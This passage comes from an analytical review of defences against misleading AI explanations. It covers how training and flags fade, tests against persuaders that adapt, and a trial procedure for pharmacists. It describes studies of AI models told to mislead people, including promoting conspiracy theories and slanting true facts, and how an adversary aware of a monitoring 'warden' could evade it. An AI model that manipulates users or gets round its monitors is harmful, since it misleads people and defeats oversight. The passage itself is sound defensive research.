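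None of these trials asked people to judge a long technical argument. The claims in the playbook experiment were typically under 20 words. Szabó and colleagues used essays that were closer in form, with several paragraphs and misused citations, but they covered everyday subjects such as brushing teeth.

Some techniques would carry over. Someone who has studied false appeals to authority could be wary when the assistant in the vaccine story claims the support of climate scientists, even if she knows no chemistry. That would give her a good reason to look for another source.

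Other errors involve no technique that gives them away. A false statement that Biden never visited troops in Poland can be worded plainly, and so can a wrong step in a physics solution. Lessons about fear or conspiracy theories would not have helped the participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment solve the exam problems.

A more basic obstacle is that an AI's false and correct arguments may use the same techniques equally often. Fake and genuine news often differ in style because they usually come from different writers with different aims, but a chatbot's right and wrong answers come from the same model, which may write both in the same confident tone. If it does, a judge who learns to distrust that tone will reject more correct arguments as well as more false ones, like the trained judges in the less favourable invented trial. The danger is smaller when a model is deliberately manipulative,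 because it may argue differently from an honest one.

For ordinary errors, it may be better to teach people about faults in reasoning than about persuasion. People missed most of the omitted steps in *Critical or Compliant?*, but an AI detector found them much more reliably once it had definitions of the error types. A short course could teach judges the same definitions, then have them practise on flawed and sound explanations, with feedback on both. We don't yet know whether this would help people, and in the playbook experiment people gained much less than a model did.

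The finding on unfamiliar topics gives some hope, since people who judge an AI's technical reasoning often know little about the subject. But those participants could understand a one-sentence claim about the Olympics. Someone who can't follow a proof may not know whether a step is missing or was left out because experts find it obvious. Training her to suspect missing steps could lead her to reject a correct proof.

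## How long the protection lasts

Almost all the trials so far tested people in the same session as the training or the warning. But a hospital that trains its staff in January needs them to still catch a chatbot's errors in June. By then, they may have forgotten what they learned, or stopped noticing a flag they see every day. People who have relied on an aid may also be no better at judging without it.

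### How quickly training fades

The best evidence on forgetting comes from news and social media posts, not AI explanations. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans and three kinds of inoculation:

- A text stated the scientific consensus on climate change and prepared readers for a misleading petition against it. Participants later read the petition and estimated what share of climate scientists think humans are causing global warming.
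- The game *Bad News* taught six techniques of online misinformation. Participants rated how reliable they found misleading posts.
- A 30-second video explained how emotional language can mislead. Participants rated how manipulative they found a set of posts, some manipulative and some neutral.

The table shows the advantage of trained over untrained people, in standard deviations. The trained people in the last column also had a booster, a second round of training eight or nine days after the first.

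| Training | Same day | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half its effect in eight days. After 29 days the effect was still 0.28, but it would have been only about 0.07 if it had kept halving every eight days or so. Most of the loss came early, as it usually does with forgetting.

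The remaining effect of the text may have little to do with reasoning. Someone who remembered only that nearly all climate scientists agree would do well on the test, even if she had forgotten how the petition misleads. The game's test scored only misleading posts, so even the large effect on the first day could partly reflect doubt about posts in general. By day 29, around half or more of the participants had dropped out, so the results from that day describe only those willing to come back.

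### Why a test helps

The video's effect seems to have lasted best, but the result in the table comes from a favourable case, because everyone in that experiment had also rated posts on the first day. In earlier experiments, the video's effect was no longer statistically significant within two weeks. Maertens and colleagues suggest that rating the posts on the first day itself worked as a booster.

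*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea directly. Two days after watching a video, people who had taken a test straight afterwards were 0.42 standard deviations better than untrained people at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. The advantage was 0.01 for people who had watched the video but not taken the test. Results were very similar when people played a game instead of watching the video.

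A course on AI errors should therefore end with practice. The finding also means that a trial can overstate how long the effects of training last if it tests the same people immediately and again a month later. The first test gives them practice that most people who watch the video outside the trial wouldn't get.

### What a booster restores

The booster for the text was a second reading. After 29 days, people who had read it twice had a larger advantage over untrained people than those who had read it once, but the difference between the two trained groups was not significant (p = .085). The booster for the game was a five-minute version, and the people who played it had no significant advantage after 29 days. The paper's statement that boosters "consistently" helped to restore the effects is therefore too strong.

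The video experiment compared three boosters. People who watched the original video again had an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations, and those who watched a video that only warned of the threat had 0.26. Both are close to the 0.23 for people with no booster. People who watched a video that explained the technique again, without the emotional music or the warning, had 0.44. Based on the published figures, this is about three standard errors above the result for no booster, so the difference is probably real.

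Maertens and colleagues conclude that how long the effects of training last depends mainly on memory. People who remembered more of the training resisted misinformation better, although they may also have been more attentive to begin with. The boosters' results don't fit the theory neatly, because people can evidently remember a lesson without applying it. Watching the original video again improved people's recall of it slightly more than the new explanation did, but hardly improved their ability to spot manipulation. The text and game boosters also improved recall much more clearly than they improved resistance.

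### Rumours during an election

Remembering a technique is only useful if it helps people reject false claims. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, measured belief in such claims. Shortly before the 2024 US presidential election, most of the 5,432 registered voters in the study talked to a chatbot, and the rest read an AI-written article. For about half of the voters, the chatbot or article refuted rumours about non-citizens voting or about dead people on the voter rolls. For the others, it covered a neutral topic. Everyone then read published articles that spread the rumours.

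The refutations lowered belief in the rumours by 0.32 points on a scale from 0 to 10, from a starting average of about 4.7. One to three weeks later, after the election, 4,385 of the voters answered again, and the estimated reduction was 0.20 points, more than a third smaller. The 95% confidence interval for the later figure runs from about 0.05 to 0.36, so the effect may have nearly vanished or not faded at all. Everyone had rated the rumours right after the training, which may have helped them remember it.

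The training also lowered belief in the rumours it had not covered, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 later. Linegar and colleagues interpret this as wider resistance to election rumours. It could also reflect a general readiness to dismiss claims of electoral fraud. The trial could not test this because it included no true reports of fraud.

The training raised trust in the national election by 0.16 points at first, but the later gain of 0.08 was not significant. By then, voters knew who had won, and Republicans' trust had risen sharply. That rise was several times as large as the training's effect, so we can't tell whether the effect faded or was hard to detect.

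### Five months on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The study's 19-second advert about emotional manipulation reached 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34, but the results come from 806 people who answered a poll within ten days and 676 who answered one five months later.

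Poll respondents saw a made-up headline and chose which of two techniques it used, fearmongering or a false dilemma. In the first poll, 60% of those who had seen the advert chose correctly, against 38% of those who had not. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap was still about 22 points.

It is surprising that the effect of such a short advert did not fade, especially since most people in the second poll had probably not taken part in the first and so had no test to help them remember. In the experiment by Capewell and colleagues, a video without a test had no measurable effect after just two days. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single technique is easy to remember.

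A simpler explanation is that the groups differed from the start. The researchers polled only people who had watched at least half of the advert, about 12% of those it reached, and compared them with people who had never been shown it. Viewers who watch half of an advert about manipulation may already be more attentive or more interested in the subject. The researchers acknowledge this self-selection, and they ran no poll before the advert that could rule it out.

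Even if the advert caused the whole gap, the poll would show only that people can name a technique. It did not measure whether they believed the headline, and it included no neutral headline that they might have wrongly called manipulative.

### Flags that people see every day

Flags appear when the judge needs them, so they don't rely on her memory, but they work only if she keeps paying attention. People who see the same warning repeatedly tend to notice it less, which psychologists call habituation. Most of the evidence comes from computer security warnings. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) warns that people could also come to notice the disclaimers on AI answers less, because these often appear regardless of topic or risk.

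A judge may also have good reason to ignore flags if most of those she has checked were false alarms. More striking colours or sounds might overcome habituation, but only a more accurate detector would solve this problem.

Trials that follow people who see error flags for weeks are hard to find. The closest is *Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of 45 frequent chatbot users. Participants installed a browser extension that uses a second AI model to check every reply for problems such as overconfidence, flattery and possible invented facts. A small label under each reply shows whether the model found any problems. Clicking the label opens an explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant passage.

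Nearly all participants said they had become more aware of the potential harms of AI, but this did not necessarily lead to a noticeable change in behaviour. The study covered awareness, chatbot use and opinions of the tool, so it can't show whether people rejected more wrong answers or whether the flags had less effect by the second week. Users can also see from the label when the checker has found nothing, which could encourage them to treat unflagged text as approved.

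*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a way to measure habituation. It splits the effect of an aid at a given time into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is what the aid would do for people who were new to it at that time. The habituation effect is the change that comes from having used it before. Suppose, as an invented example, that three groups judge the same explanations in the same week:

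| | Rejects false | Rejects correct |
|---|---|---|
| No flags | 60% | 20% |
| New to flags | 75% | 28% |
| A month of flags | 66% | 22% |

On false explanations, the immediate effect is +15 points and the habituation effect is −9, for a total of +6. But experienced users also reject fewer correct explanations than new users do. By the break-even formula, the flags help new users only if more than 35% of explanations are false, and experienced users only if more than 25% are. When errors are rare, habituation could therefore make a flag with many false alarms less harmful, although users would also catch fewer errors.

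Experience could also improve how people use an aid. They might follow it as often as before but learn to recognise when it is usually right. A trial that recorded only how often people followed a flag would miss this improvement.

### When the aid is gone

An aid can teach people skills that last after they stop using it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) tested this with 628 people, who chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. Participants made five choices alone, then 14 with help from an AI that was right on ten of them, then five more alone.

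Ordinary explanations gave only the reasons for the AI's choice, while contrastive explanations compared that choice with a likely mistake. For example, the AI might recommend pilates to a retired woman who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The contrastive explanation would be that many people would choose resistance training for her, which may build more muscle, but that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

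| Help with the 14 choices | Correct afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with a common human answer | 47% |

People who had seen the AI's choice contrasted with a common answer did significantly better than those who had seen ordinary explanations (p = .02). Ordinary explanations were not significantly better than no help. The comparisons with no help may slightly overstate the AI's benefit, because the researchers removed people who scored below 20% from the groups with AI but apparently not from the group without it.

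How much people learned was unrelated to how competent they felt, so asking them whether an aid taught them anything is a poor way to measure learning.

The contrastive explanations did not help people reject the AI's errors while it was advising them. People followed its wrong suggestions 58% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 59% of the time when they had answered first. Committing to an answer had reduced overreliance in earlier research, but here the AI then argued against that answer. The test afterwards showed that people got better at choosing exercises, but it involved no AI advice, so it did not measure whether they got better at rejecting false reasoning. It also took place in the same session, so it is unknown whether the skill lasted.

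A month-long study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. In it, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or AI-generated. A chatbot then discussed each item with them and argued for the right answer. These conversations raised their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items alone just afterwards, they were 15.3% less accurate in week four than at the start.

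Rani and colleagues warn that AI help may erode people's ability to detect misinformation. Their results are stronger evidence that people didn't learn than that they lost a skill. A lasting loss should also have lowered accuracy before each session's conversations, but that accuracy did not change significantly. Everyone used the chatbot, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline. Each test also had only four new items.

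Skills may take much longer than a month to fade. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study of accountants who had relied on an automated system for years, and whose loss of skill became clear only when they stopped using it.

The table gives the longest known follow-up for each kind of help. A blank cell means there is no known measurement after the first session.

| Help | Longest follow-up | Outcome | What remained |
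|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation text | 29 days | Estimate of the scientific consensus | 0.28 standard deviations, from 0.74 |
| *Bad News* game | 29 days | Reliability ratings of misleading posts | No significant effect |
| Video with an immediate test | 29 days | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | 0.23 standard deviations, from 0.30 |
| Video without an immediate test | Two weeks | Telling manipulative posts from neutral ones | No significant effect |
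| Instagram advert | Five months | Naming the technique in one headline | A 22-point gap, possibly there from the start |
| AI-written refutations | One to three weeks | Belief in false election rumours | 0.20 points out of 10, from 0.32 |
| Accuracy prompts | | | |
| Cognitive forcing | | | |
| Question framing | | | |
| Flags on chatbot replies | Two weeks of use | Awareness of risks and use of chatbots | More awareness, no clear change in behaviour |
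| Live warnings of manipulation | | | |
| Contrastive explanations, after removal | | | |
| Chatbot that argues for the right answer, after removal | Four weeks | Accuracy on new items without help | No gain, and lower accuracy just after each session |

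## Testing defences against persuaders that adapt

A defence can stop working even if judges remember everything they learned, because the persuader may change tactics. If judges learn to distrust appeals to fear, the persuader can mislead them with other arguments. A trial that follows judges for months won't reveal this unless the persuader can adapt too.

### Three levels of test

Trials differ in how much the persuader can do about the defence:

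- In an unaware test, the persuader has no information about the defence. It may still answer a judge's objections, but it argues as it would with anyone.
- In an informed test, the persuader receives a description of the defence and can change its arguments to suit.
- In an optimised test, the persuader practises against judges who use the defence. The researchers keep the arguments that work, or train the model on them, and repeat this until its success rate stops rising.

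A defence will usually look best when it is tested against a persuader that doesn't know about it. A competent persuader that does know should do at least as well, because it can always argue as it did before. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tested a defence with a language model as the reader instead of a person. The defence cut the success rate of attacks from 61% to 14%, but two attacks written with the defence in mind succeeded 22% and 43% of the time.

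Researchers often call a persuader "adversarial" just because it was told to mislead, so the word doesn't show which level a trial reached. No trial with human judges seems to have gone beyond an unaware test. In the DISARM trial, the agent could not have hidden its tactics anyway, because the flags came from its own plan.

### An attacker with the playbook

Guo and colleagues came close to an informed test when they checked whether their playbook of persuasion strategies could help an attacker. They had GPT-4o write 2,000 false claims about 20 events, some with no guidance and others with increasing amounts of information from the playbook. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 100 American adults to rate the claims, because the researchers did not think it appropriate to show real people so much deliberately persuasive falsehood.

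The playbook made the attacker's claims more believable. Without a briefing, the raters gave the unguided claims an average believability of 2.68 out of 7. The average rose to 2.94 for claims written using the playbook's figures on which strategies tend to appear together. Real fact-checked claims about the same events still scored higher, at 3.13.

The same raters then judged the claims after each briefing from the human experiment. Across all 2,000 claims, the reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood lowered believability by 0.07 points, the accuracy prompt by 0.17, the strategies by 0.37, and the full briefing by 0.60. The full briefing more than offset the attacker's gain for the most believable set of claims, lowering their believability to 0.32 points below where the unguided claims had started.

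That comparison is between raters with a briefing and raters without one. If everyone has had the briefing, it matters more whether the playbook still gives the attacker an advantage. The published averages allow a rough calculation:

| Guidance for the attacker | No briefing | Full briefing |
|---|---|---|
| None or limited (average of three sets) | 2.78 | 2.22 |
| Which strategies appear together in general | 2.94 | 2.36 |
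| Which strategies appear together in claims on the same topic | 2.93 | 2.19 |

The topic-specific guidance lost its advantage after the briefing, but the general guidance kept nearly all of its own (0.14 points, compared with 0.16 before). An attacker who could try both would choose the general version. This is a small example of how a defence can do worse against an optimised attack than on average across attacks.

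The attacker, GPT-4o, had access to the playbook, but this was still an unaware test. The published methods include no warning to GPT-4o that its readers might have studied the same strategies. It was instructed to use the common strategies, so many of its claims would have contained the cues that the briefing teaches people to notice. This probably made the briefing look more effective than it would be against an attacker who knew about it.

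The test also included no true claims, so it can't distinguish better judgement from a general drop in belief, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash playing the raters and found a similar fall of 0.66 points, but people may respond much less. In the human experiment, the full briefing lowered belief in false claims by only 0.23 points.

### Simulated conversations with a warden

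Wachowiak and colleagues used simulation to test their warden, the second model that privately warns the user, on a wider range of decisions than they could try with people. Language models played every role in 14 scenarios, including hiring, voting, buying software and granting access to files. In the main set of 9,408 conversations, the adversary was the most capable of three models from the same developer or model family, and its target was the least capable.

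With a warden, the adversary's success rate fell from 34.7% to 12.3%. The warden's own ability made surprisingly little difference:

| Warden | Adversary succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| As capable as the target | 13.5% |
| In between | 12.8% |
| As capable as the adversary | 10.8% |

The strongest wardens did significantly better than the weakest, but the weakest still provided most of the protection. This is encouraging, because people may one day need to monitor AI systems that are more capable than any monitor they trust.

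However, the adversary in these tests was also unaware of the warden. Its published instructions don't mention one. The warden's notes were private, and the target was told never to reveal them, so the adversary could notice only that the target was resisting. The results show that a weak warden can expose an adversary that isn't trying to hide from it. A capable adversary that knew about a weak warden might find it especially easy to predict.

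The researchers let the adversary adapt to the target by giving it a profile of the target's personality and knowledge. This made no significant difference in the simulations or the human trial. But estimates from the human trial ranged from a 19-point fall in the adversary's success to a 20-point rise, depending on the scenario, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Knowing a target's personality is also different from knowing that a second model is advising her.

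The simulated wardens reduced the success of honest agents by 14.8 points, more than the warden in the human trial did. By the break-even formula, they would improve decisions overall only if at least 40% of conversations were hostile, compared with about 20% in the human trial.

Neither figure from the simulations is a good estimate for people. The simulated targets were harder to manipulate than people, and they followed the warden's advice against an adversary much more closely. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend using the simulations to compare designs, not to estimate how easily people are misled. In one comparison, telling a target without a warden to be sceptical worked nearly as well as some wardens, although several wardens did better.

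### How persuasive are current systems?

A defence that works against a weak persuader may not work against a strong one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how persuasive recent models are, using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

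The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For a second experiment, 43 of them returned for coaching. They practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | AI's advantage |
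|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

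The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. Debaters wrote an average of 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its influence fell 4.2 points, from about 14 to about 10, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

Limiting length and speed could therefore be a defence. It needs no detector, and a persuader can't get around it by changing its tone. But whoever imposed the limit would have to control the interface, and the AI could still adapt within the limit. The experiment also didn't test whether judgement improved. Policy positions are not simply true or false, and a limit would presumably weaken sound arguments as well as misleading ones.

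### Persuasion with accurate claims

A persuader facing a fact-checker could stop making false claims. The best estimate of how much influence it would lose comes from four experiments with 3,996 American adults, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026). Participants each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

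The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o. Belief is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the second column covers claims the AI made in support of the theories:

| Model | Claims rated false | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
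| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

When allowed to lie, the AI was about as good at promoting conspiracy theories as at refuting them. Telling it to be accurate cut its success at promoting them by nearly two-thirds but did not significantly affect its success at refuting them.

In 15% of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt to and often argued against the theory. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations, which accounts for part of that reduction. In the others, the accurate AI kept 64% of the standard model's effect, or between seven and eight points. That is a better estimate of the danger from a determined manipulator, who would presumably not use a model that argued for the other side.

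These experiments don't fit any of the three levels, because the participants had no defence during the conversation. But the results for the accurate AI suggest that a persuader would keep more than half of its influence if fact-checkers forced it to give up nearly all its false claims. This estimate is rough, because it compares separately recruited groups and excludes some conversations because of what the AI did in them.

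In the fourth experiment, participants talked to newer models that were allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. A model's safeguards can therefore protect people without any effort from them, but people can't choose which model a manipulator uses.

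Corrections worked well when there were false claims to correct. After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first two experiments, belief fell to between three and six points below its starting level. Conditions were nearly ideal because the correction was immediate and specific. Some of the effect may also come from learning that the AI had instructions to mislead, which an ordinary fact-check would not reveal.

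### What can a flag catch when no statement is false?

An assistant can mislead people by paltering, which *Machine Bullshit* (2025) defines as making statements that are technically true but intentionally leave out important context. Suppose the assistant in the vaccine story said only that freeze-drying uses a lot of energy, that much of the world's energy comes from fossil fuels, and that burning them warms the climate. A fact-checker would approve every statement, but the reader might still conclude that vaccine factories are a major cause of the climate crisis.

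A persuader can also do this without leaving out facts. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 language models three favourable and three unfavourable facts about each of 160 decisions. For each decision, every model wrote a neutral summary, then another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as persuading someone to invest. The researchers then had language models compare the summaries.

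The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Even for the model that changed most, the shift amounted to leaving out one unfavourable fact in every 11 summaries. But all 12 models moved favourable facts earlier and described the facts more favourably. For example, a model might write that a cost could reach "just $8,900". The number is correct, so a fact-check would not flag it. The study didn't test the summaries on people, so it doesn't show whether such changes would mislead anyone.

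A claim-by-claim fact-check can do little about any of this, and the implied truth effect could even make it harmful.

A fallacy flag is more likely to work. In the vaccine example, it could mark the jump from "uses a lot of energy" to "major cause". But a system that flagged every such gap would also flag much good inductive reasoning. And if the assistant only hints at its conclusion, the text may contain no step to flag.

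Missing evidence is even harder to detect. In *Critical or Compliant?*, people missed most of the omitted steps, even though a careful reader could have noticed them from the text. A reader who sees three true facts about energy can't tell from them that vaccine production accounts for a tiny share of emissions, so she or her detector has to get that fact from another source.

The method in *JANUS* suggests another approach: comparing the persuader's account with a neutral one based on the same facts. A second system could write the neutral account, or list the best evidence on each side, as in the two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested. This would help the judge see what the persuader had left out or played down, even if every statement was true. The second system would have to be trustworthy and know the relevant facts. If it relied on facts the persuader chose, the comparison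 could reveal slanted wording but not missing evidence.

### Does avoiding the cues weaken the persuader?

Many defences teach people to notice surface cues, such as flattery, fear or pressure. Critics can object that these cues don't make an argument false. Once persuaders learn which cues people distrust, they can drop those cues and still argue for the false conclusion. The training will then not protect judges from these persuaders, but it will still make judges doubt honest people who use the same cues.

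But persuaders use these cues because they work, so a persuader that drops one to avoid detection will be less persuasive. The defence still helps, even when nobody sees a flag.

Both sides could be right, depending on how much the cue contributes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a persuader misleads these shares of judges:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Judges with no defence | 50% | 40% |
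| Judges with a defence | 25% | 40% |

A persuader that doesn't know about the defence keeps using the cue, and the defence cuts its success rate by 25 percentage points. Once it learns of the defence, it drops the cue, and the reduction is only 10 points, which is how much the cue had added to its success rate. If arguments without the cue had also misled 50% of judges, the defence would achieve nothing against the informed persuader.

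The number of correct arguments that judges wrongly reject doesn't shrink in the same way, because honest people have no reason to change how they argue. If the defence makes judges reject an extra 5% of correct arguments, it prevents more errors than it causes against an unaware persuader when more than 17% of arguments are false. Against an informed persuader, that threshold rises to 33%.

The evidence suggests that a persuader loses little by using a neutral tone. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) showed 205 people 40 exam questions each, with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and the explanations varied in tone and type of evidence. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7, and in most subjects they trusted neutral explanations more than emotional or flattering ones. The researchers conclude that false explanations are most persuasive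 when they resemble expert communication.

This is some evidence, though not conclusive, that avoiding obvious manipulation can even help a persuader. A neutral tone appears in six of the ten combinations of features that the researchers rank as most effective, but also in six of the ten they rank as least effective. The participants were also given no defence, so the study can't show how well a neutral tone would work against people trained to look for flattery.

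The study's main result, that average trust was almost the same for wrong answers (4.53) as for correct ones (4.59), covers only the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. People who recognised an error from their own knowledge would have given that as their reason, so this comparison would have excluded their ratings. Participants' own knowledge helped them far more than the explanations did. When they relied on it, average trust was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for correct ones.

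Experiments on persuasion by conversation are consistent with the results on tone. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the AI that beat the debaters to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found this the most effective strategy. A detector of flattery or emotional pressure might flag little in such a conversation. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants rated the arguments for conspiracy theories as stronger than the arguments against them, so their impressions of the reasoning gave them little protection.

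The reply is best supported where a defence targets something the persuader needs. When the AI gave up nearly all its false claims, it lost about a third of its influence, even counting only the conversations in which it tried to persuade. Limiting its length and speed reduced its influence by about 30%. By comparison, the playbook's strategies made GPT-4o's claims only 0.26 points more believable to simulated raters on a seven-point scale. If people respond similarly, an attacker who stopped using those strategies would lose little influence.

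A defence that penalises false claims should therefore survive adaptation better than one that looks for a suspicious tone, though it would still leave the persuader with most of its influence. To measure this directly, researchers would have to tell the persuader about the defence and then test the persuader on people who use it. Optimising the persuader against those people would also require many rounds of increasingly effective deception, which raises the ethical problem that led Guo and colleagues to use simulated raters. Simulated raters avoid this problem, but they may respond to arguments and warnings differently from people. A persuader optimised against them could seem to defeat a defence that still works for people, or miss a weakness that only people have.

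## Running a trial with the judges who will use the defence

Most people in the experiments so far were paid online participants judging material from outside their own work. A hospital that wants to protect its pharmacists from a chatbot's errors about drug doses can use those experiments to decide which defences are worth trying. But it will probably have to run its own trial to find out how much a defence helps its staff and how many correct answers it makes them reject.

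### Do results from online participants hold for experts?

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of earlier experiments, said it was unclear whether results from online workers would apply to doctors or court judges. People may rely on an AI more when they find the task hard, so a defence that helps novices might do little for experts who usually outperform the AI.

Trials with doctors show that expertise does not prevent overreliance. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

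Training in the use of AI didn't prevent overreliance either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) describe the plan for a trial with doctors in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those whose recommendations were error-free. If the other three cases were unaffected, the drop on the flawed ones was about 28 points. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison.

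In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions alone, then showed them an AI's answer with passages from its sources. The doctors rated whether each passage supported the answer before making a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in only 31 of 48 cases. Of these 48, doctors who thought a passage supported the AI's answer kept their own in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no support. Doctors who were already inclined to believe the AI may have been more likely to see support, so the passages may not have caused the whole difference.

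Doctors, then, can be misled much as other people can, but there is less evidence on whether the same defences work for them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The result is encouraging because the flags came from real models and the judges were professionals. But the abstract gives only one score for all six cases, so a larger gain on the wrong recommendations could hide a loss on the correct ones.

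Experts may also misjudge their own competence. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested how such misjudgement affects reliance on AI, using difficult logic questions and 249 online participants. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, people who overestimated their scores switched to the AI's answer 27% of the time, compared with 58% for people who judged their scores accurately. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes seemed to help the overconfident slightly, but accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underrated themselves.

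That fall may have little to do with the tutorial. He and colleagues grouped people by comparing their estimated and actual scores on six questions. Someone who got lucky on those six was more likely to be classed as having underrated herself, and would tend to do worse on the next six anyway. The before-and-after test included only people who had taken the tutorial, so it can't separate the tutorial's effect from luck. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect.

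He and colleagues also cite research in which experts discounted algorithmic advice more than lay people did. If a hospital's pharmacists already reject too much correct advice, a defence that makes them more doubtful could do more harm than it did online. The only way to find out whether they do is to measure how they judge the AI's answers without the defence.

### The procedure

The steps below use the pharmacists as an invented example.

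1. Name the error to be prevented. "Bad advice about drugs" is too vague to test. A better target is that the chatbot gives an adult dose for a child and the pharmacist approves it. The hospital should also check a sample of real answers to estimate how often they are wrong.

2. Choose a defence that acts on that error. If pharmacists know the right dose but approve answers too quickly, making them write down a dose first might help. If they would have to look it up, a flag with a link to the dosing table makes more sense. Experts should check the defence's content before the trial. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), AI-generated research questions did not improve people's overall ability to evaluate an AI's answers on specialist subjects. Experts judged only half of the "high-priority" questions likely to be useful, so the result may reflect poor questions and not a poor method.

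3. Build matched correct and false items. For each question, prepare a correct and a false answer of similar length and tone, and show each pharmacist only one of them. Real questions are best. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) used cases that keep the uncertainty, missing context and distractions of the questions doctors send to specialists. The answers should also come from the AI that staff will use, where possible. About a third of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI, which may not reproduce how people behave with a real one.

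4. Assign judges at random, not single answers. A pharmacist who sees flags on some answers may treat the unflagged ones as approved, so they no longer show how she would judge without help. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* shows that randomising single decisions gives biased results when earlier exposure to an aid changes later decisions. Only 51 of the 274 trials it reviewed dealt with such changes. If colleagues discuss the flags with each other, it is safer to randomise whole departments, though this takes more people.

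5. Include a no-help arm, a group that sees the same AI answers without the defence. Comparing each judge before and after is not enough, because a second look can change an answer by itself. In the experiment by Chanda and colleagues, the published counts imply that doctors abandoned a correct answer six times even though the AI agreed with it.

6. Measure the time spent on each answer. A defence that adds 30 seconds to each of 200 answers a day costs 100 minutes of staff time.

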